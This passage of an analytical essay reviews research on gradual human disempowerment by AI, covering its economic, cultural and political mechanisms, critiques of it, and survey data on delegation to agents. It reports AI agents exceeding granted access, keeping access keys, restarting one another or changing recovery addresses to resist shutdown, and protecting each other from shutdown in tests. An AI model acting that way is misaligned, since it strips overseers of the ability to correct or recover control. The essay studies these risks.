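Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument about the economy with consumer spending, which makes up about 70% of American output, and wages, which have taken around 60% of output for over a century. Most people can buy coffee because someone pays them for their work. If AI systems did that work, firms would pay less in wages, and producers would have less reason to care what ordinary people want. People might still grow richer from investments or welfare payments while losing their say over what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and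 energy.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas have always needed people to spread them. An idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. That safeguard would weaken if AI systems created and spread ideas among themselves. Governments depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to one funded by oil and therefore less dependent on its citizens.

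Using one of these systems to repair another may make things worse. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would have money, but they would rely on a state that no longer needed them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the oil comparison to argue that governments should tax tokens, the units of text that AI models process, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, since many of their citizens live comfortably but have little say in government.

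Other follow-ups disagree about where the process would begin. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it would begin in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, expects the economy, politics and culture to decline together while governments attend to visible emergencies and neglect slow erosion. People who delegate work lose the ability to do it, which makes resistance even harder. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people will probably have to compete with teams that combine people with AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If such teams win because they are more efficient, but the assistants distort the values in their work, influence could shift away from people even while a person is nominally in charge of every project.

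In these accounts, people can lose control even if no agent keeps a key or avoids shutdown. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it is enough for people and institutions to follow their local incentives. This is a rival explanation for the outcome that the argument from small tendencies predicts, so a fall in people's share of control over the next decade would not by itself show that agents' small tendencies had added up.

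### Why people might keep control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, contains the most detailed criticism. Its argument, like Trammell and Patel's, is based on the assumption that people would still own the machines, so the end of wages would cause extreme inequality between people but would not give AI systems control. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax most of that money and give it to people.

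The notes also raise the question of how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose power. If these leaders had aligned AI systems, which reliably do what their users want, truthful assistants could warn them of the danger and help them agree on a way out. A guess in the notes is that scenarios in which everybody loses power despite aligned AI are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

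Kulveit and colleagues give a partial reply, similar to Beren's point that owners can lose control before they lose ownership. AI systems might make decisions too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to oversee. According to the notes, imperfectly aligned systems might also make choices on people's behalf that don't represent their interests, and the whole argument is much stronger in that case. So the dispute is mostly about how closely AI systems will follow their owners' wishes. An agent that uses slightly more computing than it needs is not perfectly aligned, so the critics' reassurance doesn't rule out the argument from small tendencies.

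People who hand decisions to an aligned AI system more competent than they are could increase their effective control, much as a good accountant gives a client more control over money. This seems right as long as they can still dismiss the system, as the client can dismiss the accountant.

Jedlička, a Czech philosopher, objects that these scenarios leave out resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that every feedback process in Kulveit and colleagues' account makes the problem worse. He expects the future to branch and sometimes reverse, because societies notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology. Kulveit and colleagues do consider the objection that people would notice, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. But they give little reason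 to think that the companies would always win.

The forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that society now serves people well enough for its corrective mechanisms to work. If society serves people less well, they have less influence to lose but also weaker means of defending it.

### How much people hand over

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise agents. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from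 checking each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. That is a sensible way to catch a failing program, but it is unlikely to catch an access key that stays active after a job has gone well.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgments and could not see whether anyone reviewed the work later. The low share of irreversible actions is reassuring, but leaving an access key behind would presumably count as reversible even if nobody ever cancelled the key.

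People also delegate some kinds of decisions more than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent mostly chose which files to change and which commands to run. Choosing a stronger tool than a task needs is a decision about how to do it, so the overreach that researchers find in tests occurs where people supervise least.

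In August 2026, Anthropic went further and made automatic review the default on several subscription plans. A classifier, a program that judges whether an action is risky, now does the checking that users did by hand. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that this review matched or beat human approval in its own tests, in outside security tests and in real sessions. The claim is plausible even though the company is judging its own product. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people who approve one request after another may be tired. Automatic review could then make an agent safer while leaving its user with less direct control.

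Surveys suggest that companies are delegating quickly. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,100 IT and security managers said their organisations let AI do things that would have required human approval a year earlier. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) covers 3,600 managers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Depending on the type of AI, 54% to 59% said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without approval.

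Other companies are far more cautious. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) found that all of the wholesale firms, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms it surveyed let agents look things up but not act. The surveys covered different industries and used different questions, and the one with 3,600 managers counted chatbots and ordinary process automation as AI. Any estimate of how much authority companies have given agents should therefore have a very wide range.

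Fewer surveys cover agents' authority to spend money. Plumb's *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (2026) reports that 21% of the companies surveyed could not stop runaway spending by agents in real time. Kulveit and colleagues propose the scale of unsupervised AI spending as one measure of disempowerment, though many companies would probably struggle to supply that figure. Consumers are warier of giving agents this authority. The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reports that 68% of the 2,026 American adults surveyed used an agent at least weekly for personal tasks, but half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details even for a purchase they had requested.

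People can also give an agent some control and then have it take more. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* relays an Axios report that customers of large American banks share their login details with agents, some of which then seem to use that access to do more than their users asked. The reports don't establish any financial losses. Several of the banks are now moving to restrict agents, a small example of the resistance that Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios leave out.

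### Taking the tendency away

One way to compare the two explanations is to consider how much of the shift in control would remain if agents had no instrumental tendency. They would give up access when a task ends, ask for no more than they need and stop when told, but companies would still have the same commercial reasons to delegate to them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each year people hand over 8% of the decisions they still make and take back 20% of the decisions that agents make. The agents' share of decisions settles where the two flows are equal, at 8/(8 + 20), or about 29%. If a slight tendency in the agents makes people a tenth less successful at taking decisions back, people recover only 18% a year. The agents' share then settles at 8/(8 + 18), or about 31%, and about 93% of that shift would have happened without the tendency.

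A company could run a rough version of this test. In half of its departments, software outside the agents would enforce expiry dates, spending limits and shutdown, so that a tendency to keep things would have no effect. The other departments would carry on as usual. After a year, the company would count how many decisions staff still made in each group, and how many of the others they could take back from the agents within a day. The difference between the groups would overstate the tendency's effect, because the same controls also prevent the effects of neglect.

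### Negligible beside delegation

The example supports the view that the tendency hardly matters. Most of the shift comes from the 8% a year that people hand over for ordinary reasons, and the agents' slight tendency changes the result by two percentage points. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to this view. They don't estimate the size of instrumental tendencies, but they argue that people could gradually lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its instructions required, so aligning individual systems is not enough.

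In a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, automated companies prefer to deal with one another because it is faster. They form a closed "production web" that does not need people as workers or customers. This can happen without any of the companies hoarding anything. If this is the main danger, training agents to give up their access keys would be worthwhile but would do little to prevent it.

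But the arithmetic measures how much control people have handed over, and handing over a large share might not be a loss at all if they could take it back at any time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing influence and permanently lacking any realistic way to restore it, and notes that dependence need not lead to this.

### Small but hard to undo

On that definition, a tendency could matter a lot even if it accounts for very little of the control that agents hold. Suppose a company has put agents in charge of 1,000 accounts and decides to take them all back. It recovers 990 in a day. In the other ten, agents have changed the recovery address or restart one another whenever somebody stops them. The tendency accounts for all of the control that the company can't recover, although it affected only 1% of the accounts.

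*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the related argument that people can respond to gradual problems as they emerge, but that AI systems that seek power would push back, so a response might fail. This argument concerns much stronger power-seeking than keeping a spare key. Models in the shutdown experiments mostly complied once their orders were clear, which suggests that a company could recover most of the ten accounts by giving clear instructions. The agents that protected one another from shutdown are better evidence for the argument, though only in constructed tests.

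At present, people's habits seem to be the larger obstacle. In the survey of IT and security managers, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Help Net Security that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". They may also lack the tools to control their agents. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports a survey by Salt Labs, which belongs to a security company, in which only 17.5% of more than 380 security and technology professionals could automatically stop an agent that misbehaved. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found, however, that most of the five commercial agents it examined gave users continuing control, whereas few of the systems in the research literature let users change or revoke permissions they had already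 granted.

### Each making the other worse

Delegation and agents' instrumental tendencies might also reinforce each other. As people approve fewer actions one by one, agents have more chances to overreach unseen. In Anthropic's data, the share of unsupervised sessions rose from 20% to 40%, which would double the number of unseen cases if the rate of overreach in those sessions stayed the same. The more control agents keep, the more work it takes to remove them.

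The effect could be large if people lose skills as they delegate, as Sahoo expects. Suppose, in the earlier example, that once agents make 30% of the decisions, too few people remember how to do the work, and the rate at which people take decisions back drops to 5% a year. Without the tendency, the agents' share levels off at 29%, just below that point. With it, the share passes 30% in the thirteenth year and then climbs towards 62%. The tendency now raises the final share by 33 percentage points, compared with two before. The numbers were chosen to produce this result, and a share that levelled off at 20% would have stayed below 30% with or without the tendency.

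None of these works defends the combined position in full, but several contain parts of it. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, who worried that society would pursue whatever it can measure and that training would produce "greedy" patterns that expand their own influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* grants that "marginal uncoordinated power-seeking from many AI systems" could disempower people, and calls this possibility understudied. In its most sympathetic version of the scenario, people come to accept that AI systems sometimes pursue their own preferences, and adopt beliefs that justify what competition already pushes them to do.

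Incidents could break the loop if they made people delegate less, as the banks' response suggests. So far the evidence is mixed. Half of the respondents in the Salt Labs survey had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year, while most of the managers in the other survey were giving AI more authority than before. The surveys covered different people, so a better test would follow the same companies for a few years and record whether those that had an incident then withdrew access from their agents, and whether the agents gave it up.
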